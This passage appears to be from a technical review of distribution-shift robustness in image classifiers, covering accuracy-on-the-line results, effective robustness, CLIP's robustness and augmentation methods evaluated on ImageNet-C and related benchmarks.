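The rebuilt test sets were narrow evidence for a general rule, because they imitate the originals as closely as possible and most of the models were convolutional networks. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on copies saved partway through training. The models included modern networks as well as methods that are much less accurate on photographs, such as nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the most similar training images), random forests and logistic regression.

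For each shift, they fitted a line on probit axes.

| Training data | OOD test set | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Rebuilt test set, other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images come from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Images come from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
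| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later satellite images | Years and regions | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Rendered objects | Background textures | 39 | 0.975 |

The satellite images are a stronger test than the rebuilt benchmarks, because the shift resembles one that a deployed system would face. Models learned to recognise 62 types of building and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges, from images taken between 2002 and 2013. The OOD images date from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues also scored each model on just the region where it did worst, usually Africa, and the points still fell near a line.

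The rendered objects extend the result beyond classification to estimating an object's position and orientation in three dimensions. An estimate counts as correct if its average error is below 10% of the object's diameter. This evidence is the weakest in the table because it comes from only 39 models.

A line through hundreds of models could still hide differences between kinds of model. To look for them, Miller and colleagues took three methods of very different strength and varied one thing at a time. The weakest was ridge regression, a simple linear method applied to the raw pixels, and the other two were random features and ResNets. All three started from the line already fitted for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2.

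- **Architecture and settings.** They varied the number of random features from one to 16,384 and the depth of the ResNets from 18 to 101 layers. They also varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, by a factor of a million, along with other settings.
- **Length of training.** They tested each ResNet after every one of 350 passes through the training images.
- **Amount of data.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

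Each of these changes moved models along the line without shifting the line itself, with an R² of 0.99 in every case. So if a half-trained ResNet matches a fully trained random-features classifier on CIFAR-10, it will nearly match it on CIFAR-10.2 too. Miller and colleagues got the same result for CINIC-10, simulated fog and the satellite images. For the rendered objects, they reported the check on training-set size, which gave an R² of 0.98.

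This is surprising because a ResNet learns its own visual features while ridge regression only weighs pixels, so one might expect a shift to hurt them differently. Miller and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. They fitted the lines to standard networks only, then added some very weak classical models. These landed fairly near the extended lines for ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions). On some other shifts, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied poses and settings, the extended line predicted the weak models' accuracy less well.

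### Which corruptions follow the line

Of the two corruptions in the table, the line fits fog more closely than brightness. It leaves 1% of the variation unexplained for fog (R² = 0.990) and 6% for brightness. Relative to the spread of the models, the typical prediction error is about two and a half times as large for brightness.

Miller and colleagues found a close linear fit, with R² of about 0.94 or more, for eight of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transformation, spatter and saturation. The fit was looser for others, and several, including Gaussian noise, showed no clear line. A single average over the corruptions therefore mixes scores that ID accuracy predicts well with scores it predicts badly.

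Many of the same corruptions gave straighter plots for ImageNet networks tested on ImageNet-C. Miller and colleagues left the reason open. The two benchmarks differ in image size, number of classes and the networks people train for them, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. The straighter plots are consistent with what Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred in 2019 from a handful of networks, that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement on ImageNet-C. A corruption that scrambles the ranking of networks on CIFAR-10-C may not do so on ImageNet-C.

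### The correlation property

Miller and colleagues gave the pattern a formal definition. Let D be the ID distribution, D′ the OOD distribution and M a family of models. Let γ be a monotone function, one that either never falls or never rises as its input grows. With accuracy as the measure, D, D′ and M have the α-approximate correlation property if, for every model f in M,

| γ( accuracy of f on D ) − accuracy of f on D′ | ≤ α

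In words, one function γ converts ID accuracy into OOD accuracy for every model in the family, with an error of at most α. Both accuracies are true averages over their distributions, not scores on a particular test set.

They then conjectured that the property holds with α = 1% for several shifts, including those from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 and from the earlier satellite images to the later ones. The conjecture covers models that have undergone standard training on the task's own data, and it gives γ a specific form:

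γ(a) = Φ( slope × Φ⁻¹(a) + offset )

Different choices of γ correspond to three claims that are easy to confuse: that models keep their ranking, that the points lie on a straight line, and that the two accuracies are equal.

Models keep their ranking as long as γ is increasing, whatever its shape. The tolerance α allows exceptions, but two models can swap places only if their predicted OOD accuracies are within 2α of each other, which is two points under the conjecture. With the plain formula for ImageNetV2, that corresponds to about 1.8 points of ID accuracy. This is consistent with the very small changes in rank on the rebuilt test sets.

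A straight line requires more, because γ must have the form in the conjecture. If it does, we can predict a new model's OOD accuracy as well as its place in the ranking. The high R² values support a straight line for many shifts, but they cannot establish a tolerance of 1% for every model. CIFAR-10.1 has so few images that the 95% confidence interval for random features runs from 71.1% to 75.1%, which is wider than the conjecture's whole margin. Miller and colleagues describe their experiments as evidence, not proof.

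If the two accuracies were equal, γ would return each accuracy unchanged, but all the models that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy on both rebuilt test sets. Much of the older theory about distribution shift bounds the difference between the two accuracies, typically by some measure of the distance between D and D′. Such a bound predicts OOD accuracy precisely only when that distance is small, and the two accuracies are then nearly equal. On ImageNetV2, however, OOD accuracy is easy to predict even though it is more than ten points lower than ID accuracy.

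The linear relationship also holds only for certain models. Miller and colleagues note that randomizing some of a classifier's answers can move it off the line. For each image, a weighted coin is flipped, and the classifier answers at random if it comes up tails. Changing the coin's weight moves the classifier along a straight path on ordinary axes, which is a curve on probit axes. Such a classifier has no practical use, since it is less accurate than the original on both test sets. Pretrained models are a more practical exception. ImageNet networks used zero-shot on CIFAR-10 follow a different line from networks trained on CIFAR-10.

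### Three thousand similar transformers

More recently, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about ID accuracy in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They examined 3,000 vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information between them. Because training so many separately would take too much computation, they used three large networks that other researchers had trained so that smaller networks could be cut out of them. They cut 1,000 smaller networks from each and tested them on ImageNet-C and seven other shifted datasets, using the weights inherited from the large networks.

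They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings put three out of four pairs in the same order.

Rankings by ID and OOD accuracy agreed most closely on ImageNet-P, whose images differ least from ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C and the other six datasets, the rank correlations were relatively low, and Ho and colleagues concluded that ID accuracy might not be a very good indicator of OOD accuracy. They also divided the medium-sized group into 30 bands by parameter count and picked the network with the best ID accuracy in each band. These networks were generally not the best choices on the shifted datasets.

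This seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, but the two studies compared very different sets of models. The gap between the highest and lowest ID accuracy was 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points in Ho and colleagues' three groups, whereas Miller and colleagues' models ranged from simple pixel-based methods to strong networks.

As with the five invented models plotted earlier, a narrower range of accuracies lowers R² even when the line and the models' typical distance from it stay the same. If OOD accuracy follows a line with a slope of 1 and models typically miss it by one point, R² is 225/226, or 0.996, when ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, but 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, when the standard deviation is half a point. If the accuracies and the misses are also normally distributed, τ falls from about 0.96 to about 0.30. Both studies used ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so ID accuracy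 can plausibly predict OOD accuracy well across a wide range of models but rank similar models poorly on the same dataset.

The narrow range probably does not explain everything. On ImageNet-D, a set of difficult generated images, accuracy varied by 9.79 points within the group whose ID accuracy varied by only 1.06. ImageNet-D has about 4,800 images, enough to measure a single model's accuracy to within a point and a half, so chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain so wide a spread. On ImageNet-C, the spread grew with the severity of the corruption. For shifts like these, networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images can differ by an amount a user would notice.

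Ho and colleagues found that the most important design choice behind these differences was the embedding dimension, the number of values the network uses to represent each patch. When they held the other choices roughly constant, the average τ between embedding dimension and OOD accuracy was 0.65. Depth mattered much less, with a τ of 0.19 in the broader comparison. In a separate test on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they widened a standard transformer from 768 to 840 values, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 41.6% to 48.3%. They listed no ID accuracies beside these figures, so the gain may only reflect higher ID accuracy, as the line would predict.

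The 3,000 networks are also not fully independent, because the networks in each group share the weights of one parent. The study is good evidence about choosing between closely related networks, but weaker evidence about how a new kind of network compares with an old one.

### Choosing between models

Miller and colleagues conclude that if the correlation holds for the shifts that will occur in use, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice under those shifts. A developer could then use ordinary validation images to choose the learning rate, the network size and when to stop training, since changing any of these moves a model along the line.

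The size of the difference in ordinary accuracy matters when choosing between two networks. Suppose one ImageNet network is 76% accurate and another is 80% accurate. The plain formula gives 64.2% and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, a gap of 4.4 points, so the second network is the better choice if the conjecture is right. For networks at 79% and 80%, the predicted gap is only 1.1 points, and either network could do better. Choosing the second would still be reasonable if nothing else were known, but it would be worth testing both on shifted images.

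Estimating a system's actual accuracy under a shift, for instance to decide whether it is good enough to use, requires the slope and offset of the line for that shift. These differ from shift to shift, and finding them takes labelled images from the new setting. The models used to fit the line should differ widely in accuracy, because a few similar ones will not determine its slope. The fitted line then gives an estimate for any other model with the same kind of training.

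The hardest condition to check is whether the shift has a line at all. Miller and colleagues found that when one shift has a line, similar shifts tend to have one too. CIFAR-10 models, for example, followed a line on both rebuilt test sets and on both sets of ImageNet pictures. But corruptions that look alike to a person may not affect accuracy in the same way, and a straight line for fog is weak evidence of one for noise.

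## Effective robustness, or doing better than accuracy predicts

A model may score higher on changed images only because it is a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far it lies above the line, that is, how many more changed images it gets right than we would expect from its ID accuracy.

### Measuring the improvement

Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line gives for an ID accuracy of x. Taori and colleagues fit the line to models with standard training only, and define the effective robustness of a model f as

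effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β( ID accuracy of f )

A model on the line scores zero. Relative robustness instead compares a model with its own earlier version. If an intervention, such as a new training method, turns model f into model f′, then

relative robustness of f′ = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A is 80% accurate on the standard test set and 75% accurate on the shifted one. Model B's accuracies are 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with five for A.

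The example comes without a baseline, so we borrow a real one. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using the logit, logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ), in place of the probit:

β(x) = logit⁻¹( 0.9225 × logit(x) − 0.4896 )

For model A, logit(0.8) is ln 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.789, which is the logit of 68.8%.

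| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 80 | 90 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 75 | 76 |
| OOD accuracy on the line (%) | 68.8 | 82.3 |
| Effective robustness (points) | +6.2 | −6.3 |

Now suppose that B is the original model and A is the same model after an intervention. The intervention has raised effective robustness by 12.5 points, but relative robustness is −1. A makes more mistakes than B on both test sets, so B is the better choice.

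Suppose instead that A is the original model and B is the result of the intervention. Relative robustness is +1, and B is the better model to use because it is more accurate on both test sets. But ten extra points of ID accuracy would normally bring 13.5 extra points of OOD accuracy, and here they brought only one, so the intervention lowered effective robustness by 12.5 points.

Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful robustness intervention needs both positive relative robustness and positive effective robustness. This means that it must raise accuracy on the shifted images, and that accuracy must be higher than the network's ordinary accuracy predicts. For example, an intervention that took a standard network from 80% on the original images and 68.8% on the shifted ones to 81% and 73% would have a relative robustness of 4.2 points and an effective robustness of 3.0.

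### The 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than the usual 1.2 million images. These counts add up to 194, not 204. The interventions included adversarial training, special alterations of the training images and changes to the architecture.

Most of the interventions gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, even though many of them worked well on synthetic shifts. Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main exceptions had extra training data:

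| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Images from 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt networks | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

These gains are small. For EfficientNet-L2, the extra data reduced the expected loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5, while people do about equally well on the two test sets. The gains are also close to ImageNetV2's margin of error, which is about 0.8 points either way for an accuracy near 80%. The −0.23 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but it still shows that 300 times more data than usual does not guarantee a gain.

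Adversarial training is the clearest case of a method that improves one measure and worsens the other. Taori and colleagues used two sets of short video clips in which neighbouring frames look nearly the same to a person. They measured in-distribution accuracy on one chosen frame per clip. For out-of-distribution accuracy, they counted a clip as correct only if the model correctly classified the chosen frame and every frame within ten frames on either side.

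Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other, and their answers changed less from frame to frame. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so on the first set, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right far more often even on the worst frames. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on the chosen frames by more than the more consistent answers could make up for.

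This loss of accuracy on clean images has shrunk but not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the ten most adversarially robust models in each of its categories are 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on clean images than the median ordinary model.

Adversarial training sometimes passes the second test, though. On ImageNet-R, the collection of artworks and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Both are positive, but a reader who saw only the effective robustness would greatly overestimate the gain from the method.

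### More data or different data

Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the ImageNet training images. In another experiment they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind move a model along the line, as Miller and colleagues later found for CIFAR-10, so a model seems to need images of a different kind to leave it.

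The most striking example is CLIP, a zero-shot model that OpenAI pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the original CLIP models lose only about six.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tried to isolate the cause of its effective robustness. They considered the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of text at test time and the loss function. The subsampling results had already suggested that the number of images was not the cause.

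To test the effect of the captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images in two ways, as a CLIP model on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. The CLIP models stayed roughly on the line for ImageNet models. The best was 31.5% accurate on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, where the baseline above gives 23.0%.

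Fang and colleagues also did the reverse with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names, discarded the rest of the text and trained a classifier without a language model. The classifier was about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same data. They concluded that more diverse training images explain nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let people train on hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody has labelled.

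The captioned ImageNet models are weak classifiers, so this is not direct evidence about a model as accurate as the original CLIP. But Andreassen and colleagues reached a compatible result with a strong classifier, a network trained on JFT with class labels and no captions. They matched its classes to ImageNet's and used it zero-shot. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same.

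### What fine-tuning does to it

Both of those models were used zero-shot, which can affect effective robustness. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that zero-shot ImageNet networks follow a separate line, above the usual one and closer to the diagonal where ID and OOD accuracy are equal. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ImageNet networks were more accurate on both test sets but fell on the usual line.

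A plausible explanation is that training on CIFAR-10 teaches a network patterns that work better on CIFAR-10 than elsewhere. A zero-shot network was not trained on images from either test set's source, so it has no such advantage on either set. Even the zero-shot networks lose some accuracy on the new images, so those images are probably also a little harder for current methods.

Fine-tuning does not always bring models back to the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the earlier satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. But pretrained networks followed a different line on iWildCam, where models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and the OOD photographs come from new cameras. That line's position also seemed to depend on weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training.

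Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with a new camera angle, whereas satellite images are all taken from straight above. They did not test this. The networks trained from scratch also fit their own iWildCam line loosely (R² = 0.536, against 0.881 for the pretrained ones), so the distance between the two lines is uncertain.

Andreassen and colleagues tested pretrained networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose to a peak and then fell. By the end of training, none was left on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, the test set with unusual poses and settings. Networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount. The peak was higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on larger, more varied datasets.

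ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising during training while effective robustness fell, meaning that the network's advantage in OOD accuracy over other networks with the same ID accuracy shrank. Stopping early to keep effective robustness high would be a mistake, because the finished network is more accurate on both test sets.

At its peak, one such network correctly classified 237 ImageNet test images that every model in the standard collection got wrong. That is about 10% of the images all those models got wrong, which make up 4.8% of the test set. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

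They also tried to preserve the advantage. They thought the network might be forgetting its pretraining, so they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. This reduced the forgetting, leaving ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of letting it fall from 69% to 39%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without the added images. Keeping the old class labels did not help either, nor did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

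A later method did better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues average the weights of the zero-shot network and the fine-tuned one, number by number, to get a single new network. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives these results:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
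| Averaged weights | 87.1 | 77.4 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging raised accuracy by 8.8 points under shift and 0.9 points on ImageNet. The gain on ImageNet is very unlikely to explain the much larger gain under shift, so averaging is one of the few interventions that seem to pass both of Taori and colleagues' tests.

The problem persists in more recent work. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, fine-tuned pretrained models on a set of related datasets and found that a large pretraining dataset does not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning on six datasets and finds that OOD robustness closely tracks accuracy, which is consistent with the line.

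### Looking inside the models that leave the line

The averaged models also let researchers study what models above the line have in common. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 averaged models, made by mixing zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP networks in various proportions, with 33 other ImageNet models.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and the phases carry most of the information about edges and outlines. The researchers gradually replaced some of an image's phases with those of another image, over 100 steps, and measured how erratically each model's predictions changed. Then they checked how well this measure and ID accuracy each predicted OOD accuracy.

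| OOD test set | Models | R², ID accuracy | R², erratic response to phase changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | CLIP | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| ImageNetV2 | Others | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| ObjectNet | CLIP | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ObjectNet | Others | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-R | CLIP | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R | Others | 0.60 | 0.36 |

For the CLIP models, the phase measure was the much better predictor of accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models whose outputs varied less under phase changes had higher OOD accuracy, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be robust because these changes affect it less.

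The evidence for this is weak. The 33 CLIP models are mixtures based on only three network designs, so anything that changes smoothly with the mixing proportion could produce a high R². Among the other models, the relation was reversed, with the more erratic ones scoring higher on all three test sets. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call their results correlational and found no measure that worked best everywhere.

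On CIFAR-10, they also found that pruning, which removes many of a network's weights, and training on altered images could each lift networks above the line for some corruptions. Training on altered images helped most when the alterations resembled the test corruption, which leaves open how a developer should prepare for an unexpected change.

### Which line?

All these results depend on which accuracy is plotted on the horizontal axis. For CLIP, it is usually ImageNet accuracy, although CLIP did not learn from the ImageNet training set. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* how much this choice matters.

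Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and looked more robust. The researchers then made a second in-distribution test set from YFCC, labelling its images automatically by matching captions with class names. When the horizontal axis showed accuracy on this set instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

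Either group looks robust when the ID test comes from the other group's training data, because a model does relatively badly on an ID test unlike its own training data. The line then predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the baseline becomes

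β(x, y) = logit⁻¹( w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b )

This is a plane instead of a line, with fitted numbers w₁, w₂ and b. Effective robustness is still actual minus predicted OOD accuracy. The table compares the two baselines for ImageNet models, CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION (a collection of captioned web images) and models trained on mixtures of the two datasets. R² is calculated across all 107 models, and effective robustness is the average for the 14 trained on LAION alone.

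| OOD test set | R², one ID test | R², two ID tests | Effective robustness, one ID test | Effective robustness, two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The improvement in R² on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is far too large to dismiss on the grounds that adding a predictor can never lower R² on the models used for fitting. It also held for models that Shi and colleagues had left out of the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness across the four test sets fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. For the averaged-weight models it fell less, from 8.3 points to 4.7, though it is hard to say what the training distribution of an averaged network is.

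The same correction works on CIFAR-10. The effective robustness of ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 when Shi and colleagues added ImageNet accuracy to CIFAR-10 accuracy as a predictor. The separate line that Miller and colleagues found for zero-shot models results at least partly from their choice of axis.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. This is right under their definition of robustness, but a CLIP model can still be far more accurate on sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which makes it the better choice for classifying sketches. The result mainly helps explain CLIP's accuracy on shifted images, by showing that it goes with accuracy on images like those CLIP was trained on.

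Those images may include sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) estimates that roughly 8% to 14% of the images in a random subset of a large LAION dataset are renditions, such as drawings and paintings. If the LAION test set also contains renditions, accuracy on it partly measures the ability to recognise drawings. Controlling for that accuracy would then remove some of the advantage in question.

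The same study trained CLIP models on natural photographs only, and they did much worse on renditions than models trained on equally many images with renditions included. This seems to conflict with *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), which removed the training images that most resembled the test sets. Its models lost little accuracy and remained far ahead of comparable ImageNet models. The results probably differ because removing the closest matches still leaves many other drawings in the training data. CLIP seems to need some drawings in its training data, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test images.

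The two-test method is also hard to apply to many large models, because it requires a test set from each model's training distribution and their training data is private.

### Size, accuracy and newer models

Larger networks usually do better on changed images, but they are usually more accurate on ordinary images too. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 types of change, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, each at gradually increasing strength, and tested more than 40 classifiers on them.

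For DeiT3, a family of vision transformers in five sizes, Dünkel and colleagues calculated a partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, which subtracts the part of each that ID accuracy predicts and correlates the remainders. It was −0.358, so larger networks had, if anything, slightly lower OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy would suggest. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the improvement in OOD accuracy with size to better ID accuracy.

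Five sizes of one design are not much evidence, and the choice of ID test matters here too. On the unchanged generated images, all five networks were 91% or 92% accurate. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 77% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. If we take the unchanged generated images as the ID test, size does seem to add effective robustness.

The benchmark also includes models with much broader training:

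| Model | Accuracy, no change (%) | Accuracy, strongest change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet | 93 | 79 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 87 | 81 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 92 | 86 |

CLIP starts six points behind ConvNeXt and finishes two points ahead, the pattern of a model above the line. But the comparison may favour CLIP and DINOv2, a family of networks trained on a large collection of images without labels or captions. Dünkel and colleagues used these two models to filter out generated images that no longer showed the right object, which may have removed some images that were hard for either model.

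Other recent studies find that models trained on web-scale data can still fail on distorted images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowers zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. Forty models that all scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C had more widely spread scores on LAION-C, so models with similar ImageNet-C scores can still differ in how well they handle new distortions.

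More training data also doesn't reliably make a model more robust than its accuracy predicts. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and finds that, for CLIP models, more data brings little benefit without quality control. That result concerns adversarial perturbations, but it resembles what Taori and colleagues saw with the 300 million JFT images.

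*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. In two model families, accuracy rose with size while robustness stayed about the same or got worse, especially when the experimenters laid misleading text over the image. Changing an image corrected more of the larger models' wrong answers, but also made more of their right answers wrong.

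## Whether a better ImageNet-C score means robustness to other changes

Suppose that a new training method lowers a network's mCE and leaves its accuracy on clean images unchanged. The network then has more effective robustness to 15 particular corruptions. A developer usually worries about other changes too, including some that nobody has thought to test. One argument connects the two:

1. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are varied enough to represent many other changes to an image.
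2. The network did not see them in training, so it cannot simply have learned to undo each one.
3. A lower mCE therefore shows that the network has become more robust in general.

The argument also assumes that mCE describes the network itself and does not depend on how researchers run the test.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Many of the largest gains on ImageNet-C come from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. *AugMix* (2019) sends each image through several chains of simple, randomly chosen operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of colour levels, and then blends the results. Blending keeps the variety with less damage than one long chain, which can quickly ruin an image. AugMix also adds a term to the loss that penalises the network when its outputs differ between versions of the same image.

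*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which makes stranger pictures by passing photographs through a network built either to compress images or to increase their resolution. During this processing, DeepAugment zeroes, negates or otherwise scrambles some of the network's weights and internal signals. The output still shows the same object, but with odd textures and colours. The classifier trains on these pictures together with the clean ones.

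Schneider, Rusak and colleagues report in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) that AugMix lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.3, DeepAugment lowers it to 60.4, and the two together lower it to 53.6. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network and the best in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original table, had an mCE of 62.2. Neither method trains on the test corruptions, so both follow the benchmark's rules.

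### Corruptions that resemble the training images

Leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough, because a different operation can produce a similar picture. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with one simple operation each and tested them on motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating helped a great deal, but colour changes did not help. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of an image, and shifted copies look blurred when overlaid.

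To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues took a network with ordinary training and recorded the values in its last hidden layer, h(x), for an image x. They described an operation t by the average change that it makes to those values:

f(t) = average over x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

An augmentation method can produce many different operations. Its distance from a corruption is the distance between the corruption's average position and the closest of these operations. If A is a large random sample of the operations and C is the corruption at a given severity, then

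distance(A, C) = minimum over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average over c in C of f(c) ‖

They used the closest operation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training images came closer to a corruption usually made fewer mistakes on it. Brightness was an exception.

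If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from those in ImageNet-C. The ten include sparkles, checkerboard patterns and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 with standard augmentation made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. They called the new set ImageNet-C with a bar over the C, written here as ImageNet-C-bar.

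| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error (%) | Improvement (points) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 17.1 | 48.3 | 9.4 |

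Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, scores almost the same as AugMix on ImageNet-C. But on the new corruptions it keeps only an eighth of its improvement, while AugMix keeps more than half, a difference that their ImageNet-C scores did not predict.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other things, such as extra data or a different architecture. Two did slightly worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C and three did better, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

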